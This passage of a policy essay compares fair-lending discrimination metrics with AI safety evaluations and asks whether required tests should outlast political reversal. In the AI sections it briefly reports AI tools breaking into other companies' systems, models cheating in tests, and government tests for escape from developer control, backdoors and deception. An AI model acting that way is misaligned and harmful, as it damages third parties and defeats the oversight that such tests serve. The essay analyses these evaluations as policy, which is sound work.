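Correcting the error is harder than finding it, because adding two points to the predicted risk of everyone in group B would be disparate treatment. The lender would have to find a lawful variable that explains the difference, if one exists. A successful correction would probably lead the lender to charge group B more or approve fewer of its members. If it refused another 50 people from group B, that group's approval rate would fall to 40 per cent and the adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

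The same test would help group B if the model had overstated its risk. Accuracy doesn't always favor the same group, which makes it easier to defend politically. Critics of disparate impact who worry about quotas have little reason to object to a bank that wants correct predictions. But people who supported testing to widen access to credit could find that it produces evidence for narrowing it.

The guidance is also a weak basis for a duty to test. According to the Federal Reserve, examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover lenders that are not part of a banking organisation. It also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so Earnest's automatic rejection rule might not count as a model.

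The OCC announced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The bulletin says the agencies will soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank may test calibration by group, but the new guidance gives it no specific reason to.

### What profits and default rates can reveal

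In the 1950s the economist Gary Becker proposed using profits to detect discrimination. A lender that is prejudiced against a group will lend to its members only if they are unusually good prospects, or will charge them more than their risk warrants. Loans to that group should then earn more than loans to others. Critics of the Boston mortgage study made a simpler version of this argument using default rates.

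This outcome test does not suggest that the invented lender was harsher on group B. Suppose it makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 12 per cent interest, and borrowers who default repay nothing. Its average profit is $64 on a loan to group A and about $42 on a loan to group B. If the lender had required group B applicants to be more likely to repay, one might expect their loans to default less often and earn more than group A's.

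But as Browne and Tootell told the Boston study's critics, averages reveal little about how a lender treats borrowers near its cut-off. The same default rates could come from a lender that discriminated against group B:

| | Safer borrowers | Riskiest borrowers approved | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 with a 3 per cent risk | 150 with an 11 per cent risk | 5 per cent |
| Group B | 150 with a 3 per cent risk | 300 with a 9 per cent risk | 7 per cent |

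This lender is stricter with group B, but group B's approved borrowers still default more often on average because fewer of them are very safe. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Average default rates can also differ when a lender applies one cut-off to everyone, if one group has more people just below the cut-off.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem when a lender sets interest rates according to risk. If the lender charges each borrower enough to earn the same expected return, its profits should be similar across groups, even if the groups differ in risk. The invented lender charges everyone 12 per cent, so its profits are no more informative than its default rates.

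### The fintech audit

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit at a large, unnamed US online lending platform. The researchers had records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every variable in the platform's underwriting model. Software made all the decisions about approval and price. The platform had not recorded race or gender, so the researchers estimated them from names and addresses.

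They combined each group's loans into one stream of payments and calculated its internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent a year, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7 per cent. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Relative to the risk they turned out to pose, Black borrowers had received cheaper credit than the other racial and ethnic groups, and men had received cheaper credit than women.

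Coots and colleagues found that differences in risk did not explain the lower returns from Black borrowers and men. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and these groups were among the riskiest, so it had set some of its highest targets for them. The researchers also checked whether Black borrowers and men might have been better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. Using a separate set of applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first loan requested, and found the same pattern.

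The most likely cause was poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or gender. It predicted defaults well for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but clearly underestimated them for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. The platform's prices fitted this explanation, since among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

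A second model that included race and gender was calibrated for every group, but its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the first model, a difference well within the margin of error. A bank that judged its model only by overall accuracy would have seen almost no reason to investigate.

The second model would have cut approval rates for Black applicants by about three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Approval rates for women would have risen by 1.5 points. Fair lending law forbids lenders from using such a model because it treats people differently by race and gender. Coots and colleagues see a conflict between two ideas of fairness: requiring lenders to ignore group membership, and requiring them to charge people with the same risk the same price.

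The evidence on pricing at this platform is strong because the researchers had access to the lender's full set of variables, which few outsiders have had. It covers one company's loans from one year, though the researchers cite similar errors in ordinary credit scores. Errors in estimating race may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were. More importantly, the audit cannot show whether the platform wrongly refused people. If it had turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, the profits would still have looked fair.

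Becker's test also depends on a legal rule. Coots and colleagues treat an unexplained difference in price as a form of disparate impact, which the CFPB's amended credit regulation no longer recognises. Women at this platform paid more than their risk warranted, apparently because of an unintentional error. A disparate treatment claim would probably fail for lack of intent, and adding gender to the model to correct the error would itself be disparate treatment.

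### Why the invented lender gets different answers

| Test | What it compares | Result for the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Approval rates | 0.75, a warning of harm to group B |
| Proxy test | Each group's share of applicants with high debts | Debt is not a proxy |
| Unfairness | Accuracy lost and disparity removed | The alternative model is better |
| Calibration | Predicted and actual defaults | The model understates group B's risk |
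| Outcome test | Defaults or profits across groups | No sign of a harsher standard for group B |

These results can all be correct. The adverse impact ratio covers all 1,000 applicants from group B, including the 550 whom the lender refused. Calibration and outcome tests cover only the 450 who received loans, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. The lender may be underestimating the risk of the people it accepts while refusing others who would have repaid. The alternative model suggests that the lender is refusing such people, because that model approves more of group B without raising expected losses. Neither repayment test would have led the lender to look for that model.

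Changing the legal justification therefore usually changes what is measured. Proxy tests still review a model's inputs but no longer compare outcomes. Calibration and profit tests still compare groups, but they measure whether the lender judged risk correctly, not whether it could have approved more people at no extra cost. Unfairness law comes closest to preserving the search for a less discriminatory alternative, but it is also the most exposed to the objections that ended the effects test, because it still treats a disparity between groups as an injury.

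People who think lenders should simply charge the same price for the same risk may consider this an improvement, because in their view the adverse impact ratio was always a poor measure that ignores repayment. Those who think a lender should remove barriers it does not need will see a serious loss. Much of this disagreement is about which norm lenders should follow, and better statistics cannot settle that.

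The substitute tests could preserve a lender's ability to test for disparate impact. A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to check for racial proxies, or to compare calibration or profits across racial groups. With that data and the staff to use it, the lender can calculate an adverse impact ratio from its application records with almost no extra work. A lender that kept testing only for accuracy could therefore resume disparate impact testing quickly if a court or a later administration required it.

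## Are AI safety evaluations exposed to the same kind of reversal?

AI safety evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it stays under its developer's control. They are mostly run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Since January 2025 the US government has rejected some of the properties it once wanted tested, kept others, and added political bias to the list. Almost none of these changes required an act of Congress, because no federal statute made developers run the tests.

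| Change | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 US order, January 2025 | Compulsory reports of safety tests; instructions to reduce algorithmic discrimination | Voluntary testing before release | Nothing |
| New name for the UK institute, February 2025 | Bias | Chemical, biological and cyber risks | A team on criminal misuse |
| New name for the US institute, June 2025 | "Safety" in the title | Chemical, biological and cyber risks | Hidden behaviour in foreign models |
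| Instruction to revise the US risk framework, July 2025 | References to misinformation, diversity and climate change, once the revision is finished | The rest of the framework | Nothing |
| US neutrality order and guidance, July and December 2025 | Nothing directly | Developers' usual documentation | Political bias |
| US cybersecurity order, June 2026 | Nothing | Voluntary testing before release | A classified test of hacking ability |

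### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It addressed models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists reducing algorithmic discrimination among the order's other aims.

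President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, ending the duty to report security tests along with the work on discrimination. According to CIO Dive, he called the reporting duty overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Regulation B's effects test lasted fifteen months after the president ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact, but the reporting duty ended at once because a president had created it by order and his successor could revoke that order.

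Voluntary testing continued. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces today's testing of unreleased models to that period.

### The British and American institutes

Britain changed its institute first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that a new team would study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In a letter published by the UK Parliament (2025), Kyle listed the risks that remained in its remit: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud.

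Kyle maintained that little had changed, saying in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". But LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, had told it to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Both accounts can be true if bias was in the remit but never central to the work. In that case, the institute lost few tests for bias, but it also lost its mandate to start new ones. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, among the critics.

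The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new remit still kept the main security tests. Staff were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in American adversaries' AI systems. The remit did not mention bias. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown to exist, although "such as" gives officials some freedom to add other risks.

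In 2026 the centre changed its name again, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre almost exactly the same remit as the 2025 statement did, with "SI" in place of "AI". A taskforce on national security testing also survived the first renaming. It began with experts from six departments and agencies and had members from more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

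### The federal risk framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework describes trustworthy AI as safe, secure and "fair, with managed harmful bias", among other qualities, according to AGORA's summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than sixteen months later, NIST still describes the revision as in progress.

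The instruction mentions diversity, equity and inclusion but not bias, so a revised framework could still advise a hospital to check whether a diagnostic model makes more errors for one sex than the other. Whether it includes such advice will show how far the government objects to comparing groups at all. The revision may have little practical effect, since the framework sets no thresholds or penalties and companies can keep using the 2023 version.

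### Political neutrality as a new metric

On the day it published the Action Plan, the White House issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order limits federal agencies to language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideological biases it aims to keep out.

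In the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a test method. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* says the guidance directs vendors to measure political bias, but agencies decide whether to ask for those measurements.

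Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of requests for a campaign speech. The two requests in each pair are identical except for the candidate's party. The model writes 95 speeches for one party and 76 for the other. Dividing 76 by 95 gives 0.80. The adverse impact ratio is calculated the same way, but with racial groups instead of parties. A developer might answer that more of the second party's requests would have required false claims. The agency would then have to decide whether the gap was justified, as a court does at the second step of a disparate impact case.

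The neutrality principle is also somewhat ambiguous about whether it governs intent (disparate treatment) or results (disparate impact). One part forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, so a gap between paired answers would not by itself prove a breach. Another part requires the model itself to be neutral, which seems closer to a rule about results. Vought did not set a threshold or an official test.

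Vought told agencies to make the relevant contract terms material, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers instructions on applying the two principles. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there where practicable.

This metric could also be reversed. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, and a later president could revoke the order in a day. The administration stopped asking about one kind of bias and started asking about another, which shows that it does not object to measuring bias in general.

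### The return of pre-release testing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed federal officials and led the White House to back some safety measures. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

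The order sets up a test of hacking ability in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

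Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. CIO Dive reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of the president's advisers thought too long.

The order provides for a norm, a metric, a threshold and a tester, but no penalty, and outsiders cannot see the metric or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch a mistake because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on AI developers for money.

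The White House completed the testing framework in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

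The testing centre has meanwhile become less independent. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a June report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. The centre still publishes methods and at least some results for Chinese models, but it seems to have stopped publishing results for American ones. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves people's ability to do something.

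In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

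### Whether support from both parties explains what survived

A common explanation for this pattern is that Republicans and Democrats both want to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but disagree about whether group disparities matter. Some direct evidence supports this explanation. When the US institute first changed its name, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited bipartisan support for the survival of its core mission. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, jointly asked the administration for safety standards and independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that they also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape the closed environments where developers test them.

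The reporting duty ended in January 2025 despite support from both parties. It covered the same cyber and biological dangers that the government later tested for voluntarily. Bipartisan support seems to have protected the measurements much better than it protected the obligation to make them.

Cyber and biological tests also fared differently, although both parties support them and the centre remains responsible for both. Only hacking ability was the subject of a presidential order, which came within two months of the Mythos announcement and required officials to set a threshold. No comparable event had brought biological risk to the White House's attention. The 2026 revival was therefore probably due more to alarming incidents than to agreement between the parties. Competition with China is another likely cause, since the centre also compares American models with foreign ones.

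The British case complicates the other half of the explanation, because it shows that a bias metric can lose its place at a safety institute without anyone calling it illegitimate. The Labour government that dropped bias from its institute's work had not rejected discrimination law, and Kyle wrote in his letter that others were dealing with the subject. He may have wanted a narrower institute, or to avoid a quarrel with Washington, where President Trump had taken office less than four weeks earlier.

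### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three cover severe harms and a handful of very large developers, which makes them much narrower than the AI Act that Colorado's legislature repealed.

SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its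 developer's control.

The state defines the harm and lets the developer decide how to measure the risk. The developer must publish a framework explaining the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it assesses them and what it does when a model crosses one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days.

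New York's law works similarly. *New York RAISE Act*, by the trade publication The Paypers (2026), reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The article describes Illinois's law as similar. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state.

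Each developer is judged against its own framework. Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices with a task related to biological weapons. In both tests, 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 45 per cent succeed with it, an uplift of 35 percentage points. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards above 20 points, and the second's requires them above 50. If both release their models without those safeguards, only the first has broken its framework, although the models are equally dangerous.

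This design gives opponents little to attack. California has no official uplift score that a future governor could call alarmist or a court could call arbitrary. The law also does not require anyone to compare racial groups, so the Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado does not apply. Because developers set their own thresholds, they have a weaker claim that the state is forcing an opinion on them. They could still object to having to publish the thresholds, and these laws could become targets of the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

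A cautious developer takes on more legal risk than a careless one. A company can reduce that risk by writing a vague framework or raising its thresholds. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so the public can at least see when the company weakens it. But disclosure helps only if customers, journalists or legislators respond.

Independent audits could make the frameworks harder to ignore, since auditors can look at test records the public never sees. But audits that only check whether developers kept their promises would not fix weak thresholds. In the example, an honest auditor would pass the second developer. An auditor who could also judge whether 50 points was a reasonable threshold would add much more, but would need an outside standard, which opponents could then attack.

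### How safety testing compares with fair lending

Fair lending metrics are more mature than AI safety metrics. A lender can calculate an adverse impact ratio from thousands of real decisions, and critics of the ratio mostly argue about what it means. AI safety testers are still working out how to get reliable measurements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has also published research on models that cheat in tests.

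Small samples are part of the difficulty. If the developers in the example tested 40 novices with the model and 40 without it, the uplift of 35 points would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53, a range that includes both developers' thresholds. By contrast, the invented lender's gap of 15 points was more than six times its standard error. An official could therefore dismiss the uplift result on technical grounds without rejecting the norm.

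Victims of lending discrimination can also sue, at least over mortgages, whatever the president thinks of disparate impact. Most AI safety tests aim to prevent harms that have not happened yet, so there is usually nobody to bring a case. The companies whose systems AI tools broke into in 2026 may have ordinary legal claims, but over the break-ins rather than the developer's testing. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The law protects employees who report dangers, and they may be the closest it has to private enforcers.

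Frontier developers also don't face anything like the bank examinations that seem to have been lenders' main reason for testing. The federal government sees an unreleased AI model only if the developer agrees. Illinois's audits will come closest to routine inspection, but developers have until 2028 to prepare for them, and governments elsewhere may not see the results.

Safety evaluations have a political advantage, because no party opposes knowing whether a model can help make a nerve agent, whereas disparate impact divided the parties long before 2025. But fair lending had a 1968 statute, decades of court decisions and many possible plaintiffs, which is why some of it survived a hostile administration. Federal safety testing has much weaker legal support. An administration that lost interest could let the voluntary agreements lapse, leave posts unfilled or keep the results secret, all without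 declaring the metrics illegitimate, and the current administration has already left posts unfilled and kept results secret.

### The safety measures most open to attack

Tests of what a chatbot refuses to say are the most exposed to reversal, because the same behaviour can count as safety or censorship. If a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous questions about biology and 20 of 100 harmless ones, a safety tester would emphasise the 90 and a critic the 20. Lutnick has already used the word "censorship" about the old institute's standards, and Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors what kinds of output their safety filters restrict. Filters for weapons instructions would be easy to defend, but filters for hateful or misleading speech would be harder.

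Measures of misinformation and political persuasion are also exposed to reversal. A tester who scores a model on false claims about an election needs an answer key, and the parties may disagree about what belongs in it. The White House has already told NIST to remove misinformation from the risk framework. Testers can avoid judging truth in persuasion tests by measuring only how far a model shifts people's opinions, but they still have to choose the topics.

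It is harder to say how exposed tests for deception and loss of control are to reversal. They depend on judgments about what a model was trying to do, and a sceptical official could say that such risks are not "demonstrable". Before 2026 the tests might have been easy to dismiss on those grounds. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, and the senators' request for tests of whether models can escape, make that dismissal less plausible, though a long period without incidents could make it plausible again.

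Tests for biological and chemical risks look fairly safe from outright rejection. But good ones can require dangerous information, which gives officials a respectable reason to classify them. If officials do, outsiders can't tell whether testing has stopped.

Hacking tests have the strongest official support today, but the government could change their purpose. A high score is a reason for caution when deciding whether to release a model, and also a reason for a military or intelligence agency to buy it. The NSA, which sets the threshold under the 2026 order, has reasons to care about both decisions. Officials could keep the same benchmark but treat a high score mainly as a sign of national strength.

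## Should a required test outlast the political rejection of its purpose?

An elected president has a strong claim to decide what the executive branch enforces. Disparate impact testing continued after April 2025 largely because judges refused to end settlements, Congress left the statutes alone, and states kept their own laws, all of which limited that power. People who consider the doctrine a mistake see these limits as obstacles to correcting it. Anyone who argues for durable testing therefore has to explain why winning an election should not be enough to end it.

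### The case for letting the test go

Many critics would oppose disparate impact liability even if every court found it constitutional. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that nearly every qualification employers use has a disparate impact on some group. If so, almost any employer could be accused of violating Title VII, and the EEOC has very wide discretion over whom to pursue.

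The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* replies that a complainant must show a significant or substantial disparity, not just any difference. But statistical significance alone is a weak filter for large employers. If an employer selects 50 per cent of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49 per cent of 100,000 from another, the gap is more than four standard errors, even though the adverse impact ratio is 0.98. A rule based on the size of the gap, such as the four-fifths rule, protects employers much better.

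But it also gives them a number to aim for. Fa (2014), in *How would you avoid disparate impact liability?*, imagines an employer who gives 100 applicants the same fair test and hires the top 20 scorers. If each of two groups supplies 50 applicants and the employer hires 12 from one and eight from the other, the ratio of their hiring rates is 0.67. Swapping one candidate changes the hires to 11 and nine and raises the ratio to 0.82. The employer has then escaped the warning by rejecting a higher scorer because of race, and that person will probably never find out.

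The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) answers that an employer who makes race-based decisions to avoid a disparate impact claim breaks the existing ban on intentional discrimination. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court also held that balanced final numbers do not excuse an unjustified test that screened people out at an earlier stage. Balanced numbers can still make a lawsuit less likely, and there seems to be no good evidence of how often employers make race-based decisions to achieve them.

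The moral objection does not depend on what employers do. The White House describes its goal as a system in which "success is determined by individual merit" and not by group outcomes. On this view, a fair test treats two people with the same score alike, and the average scores of their groups are irrelevant. The law professor Primus argues that disparate impact statutes are constitutional, but accepts that they are race-conscious and designed to reallocate opportunities between racial groups.

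Supporters answer that an unnecessary barrier was never a good measure of merit, so removing it is fairer to everyone it kept out. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* is a good example. Some opponents seem to see the strength of this argument. The America First Policy Institute's *Equal Treatment & College Degree Barriers* recommends that Congress prohibit the doctrine at every level of government, but also that agencies judge college degree requirements by the same disparate impact standards as high school diplomas.

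Critics add that no majority ever chose the doctrine. Morenoff (2026) recounts in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that in 1964, while the US Senate was debating the Civil Rights Act, an Illinois official ruled that Motorola could not use an aptitude test that fewer Black than white applicants passed. No senator defended the ruling on policy grounds, and the bill stalled for weeks until Senator Everett Dirksen negotiated changes, including a clause that tied court remedies to "intentionally" unlawful practices. Morenoff, who runs the American Civil Rights Project, concludes that *Griggs* imposed a rule the Senate had refused.

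This is fairly good evidence about 1964, but much weaker evidence about the law since 1991, when Congress set out how a worker can win a disparate impact case. Morenoff replies that Congress left the statute's prohibitions unchanged, but it would be strange for Congress to write the procedure for a claim it thought did not exist.

### The case for making it last

Rights exist partly to restrain majorities, and supporters of disparate impact often defend it as such a restraint. The doctrine is an awkward example of one, because the Constitution does not require it and a majority in Congress could abolish it at any time.

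Supporters of keeping a required test have a stronger argument when they ask who rejected its purpose. An executive order does not repeal a statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion did not amend Title VII. In employment, the president's view conflicts with amendments that both houses of Congress passed and an earlier president signed, whereas in credit the CFPB was undoing another agency's regulation. The democratic case for keeping the test is therefore much stronger in employment, where Congress voted.

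A statute's survival doesn't prove that the public wants it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, cite a finding that a policy change has only a 39 per cent chance of becoming law even when three-quarters of Americans support it.

Repeated reversals are also expensive. The EEOC added pay to its workforce reports in 2016 and dropped it by 2020, so employers prepared for a requirement that did not last. After the June 2026 opinion, firms had to reconsider whether to keep checking their hiring tests for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). But a permanent end to disparate impact would also give firms stability. Consumer Finance Monitor praises the CFPB's 2026 credit rule for making lenders' obligations more certain. The expense of reversals is therefore a reason to settle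 the question either way.

The argument about lost evidence applies to testing in particular. According to Hsu, EEOC investigators often looked first at an employer's workforce report. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, said the reports helped the agency decide quickly which employers to focus on. Former officials quoted in Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) add that employers used the industry figures to spot problems in their own workplaces early.

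The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, answers that investigators can still subpoena the data. But they need a reason to open an investigation, and comparing employers was one way to find one. Ogletree Deakins reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, also objected that obtaining records through legal process could make investigations longer and more expensive.

A later commission could bring back the reports, but it could recover data for the missing years only if employers had kept it. Some will have. DirectEmployers (2026) noted in July that separate record-keeping duties under the federal hiring guidelines were unaffected. In lending, anyone with old names and addresses can estimate race years later. But if a lender deletes an old model, nobody can rerun it to see whether a fairer version would have worked as well.

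### Protecting a norm and protecting the ability to measure

Political scientists and lawyers use "entrenchment" to mean making a policy unusually hard to change. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) defines it more narrowly, as passing a law that includes a rule about its own repeal. For example, a law that bans bicycles in the park might add that "only a two-thirds majority may change this". The rule has to cover itself as well as the ban, or a simple majority could repeal the rule first and then the ban.

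The Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that one legislature may not bind the next. Posner and Vermeule disagree, arguing that a government sometimes needs to make promises that people can rely on. For example, a lender might charge a government less interest if a later government could not easily repudiate the debt. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied that formally entrenching a law against later legislatures is different from other obstacles to change, and a more serious problem.

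None of the discrimination statutes is entrenched in this sense, because Congress can repeal any of them through ordinary legislation. They are closer to what Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment, in which a policy lasts because it creates defenders or moves decisions to friendlier institutions. Their main example is Social Security, the federal pension system, which has no special legal protection but has millions of recipients who vote. The sociologist Paul Starr, whose manuscript Levinson and Sachs cite, distinguishes the entrenchment of power, policy and structure.

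Both sides of the disparate impact dispute have used functional entrenchment, whether or not they meant to. Private lawsuits moved decisions from agencies to courts. Demand for testing supported companies such as BLDS and SolasAI, which are now suing to preserve it. Opponents used the Congressional Review Act to keep the CFPB's car-loan bulletin from coming back.

Levinson and Sachs doubt that anyone can find a neutral baseline for judging such moves. A law that strengthens unions helps Democrats stay in power, a law that weakens them helps Republicans, and leaving the law alone also helps one party or the other. Likewise, a duty to collect figures by race makes the effects test easier to defend, and ending that duty makes the test harder to revive. The democratic objection to durable regimes therefore applies to durable reversals too.

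The objection that a required test restricts an elected majority has less force against protecting measurement than against protecting a norm. Protecting a norm makes it hard for a government to stop penalising unjustified disparities, which limits what today's majority can do. Protecting measurement means keeping the records needed to calculate those disparities, even if the current government does nothing with the results. This costs money but preserves a choice for the next majority. A government can stop using data quickly, but one that takes office in 2029 cannot go back and collect the data for 2027.

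Critics of disparate impact could use the records too. They would need data on outcomes by group to show that employers had been hiring by quota, or that borrowers did no worse after the effects test ended.

### Whether measuring already takes a side

The best objection to this distinction is that counting people by race requires first deciding that race is worth counting. The EEOC (2026) made a version of this argument in proposing to end the workforce reports. The reports' categories allow comparisons between Asian and white workers but not between Korean and Indian workers, so they direct attention towards some kinds of discrimination and away from others. The categories have also changed for reasons that are hard to connect with enforcement. The first reports did not include people with origins in the Indian subcontinent in any minority group, and the forms for local governments and schools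 in the 1970s counted them as white.

People may also act on the figures. Lucas told Hsu that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, some companies published their workforce data, then made hiring decisions by race and sex and paid managers bonuses for meeting diversity targets. The EEOC also worries about the opposite mistake, in which an employer with balanced numbers wrongly concludes that it has nothing to fix. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact*, Padfield extends the objection to software, arguing that fairness metrics encourage developers to adjust a hiring model until it produces equal results across groups.

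Morenoff goes furthest, reading Title VII to prohibit even making a list of employees by race, whatever anyone does with it. The statute forbids employers to "classify" workers by race in ways that would tend to deprive them of opportunities. Morenoff would apply this by asking what information a hypothetical bigot would want before handing out jobs, and a list of employees by race is that kind of information. Morenoff also thinks the EEOC has been inconsistent, because for decades it advised employers not to ask applicants about race but required them to report the race of the people they hired.

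This interpretation goes much further than anything the courts have adopted. Under it, employers could not check their own decisions for bias against anyone, including white applicants. Employers could address the worry about the bigot by keeping the list away from whoever makes the decisions, as many lenders do when they hide racial data from the people who build their models. Lucas argued that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of its employees, which would restrict access but would still require somebody to have the data.

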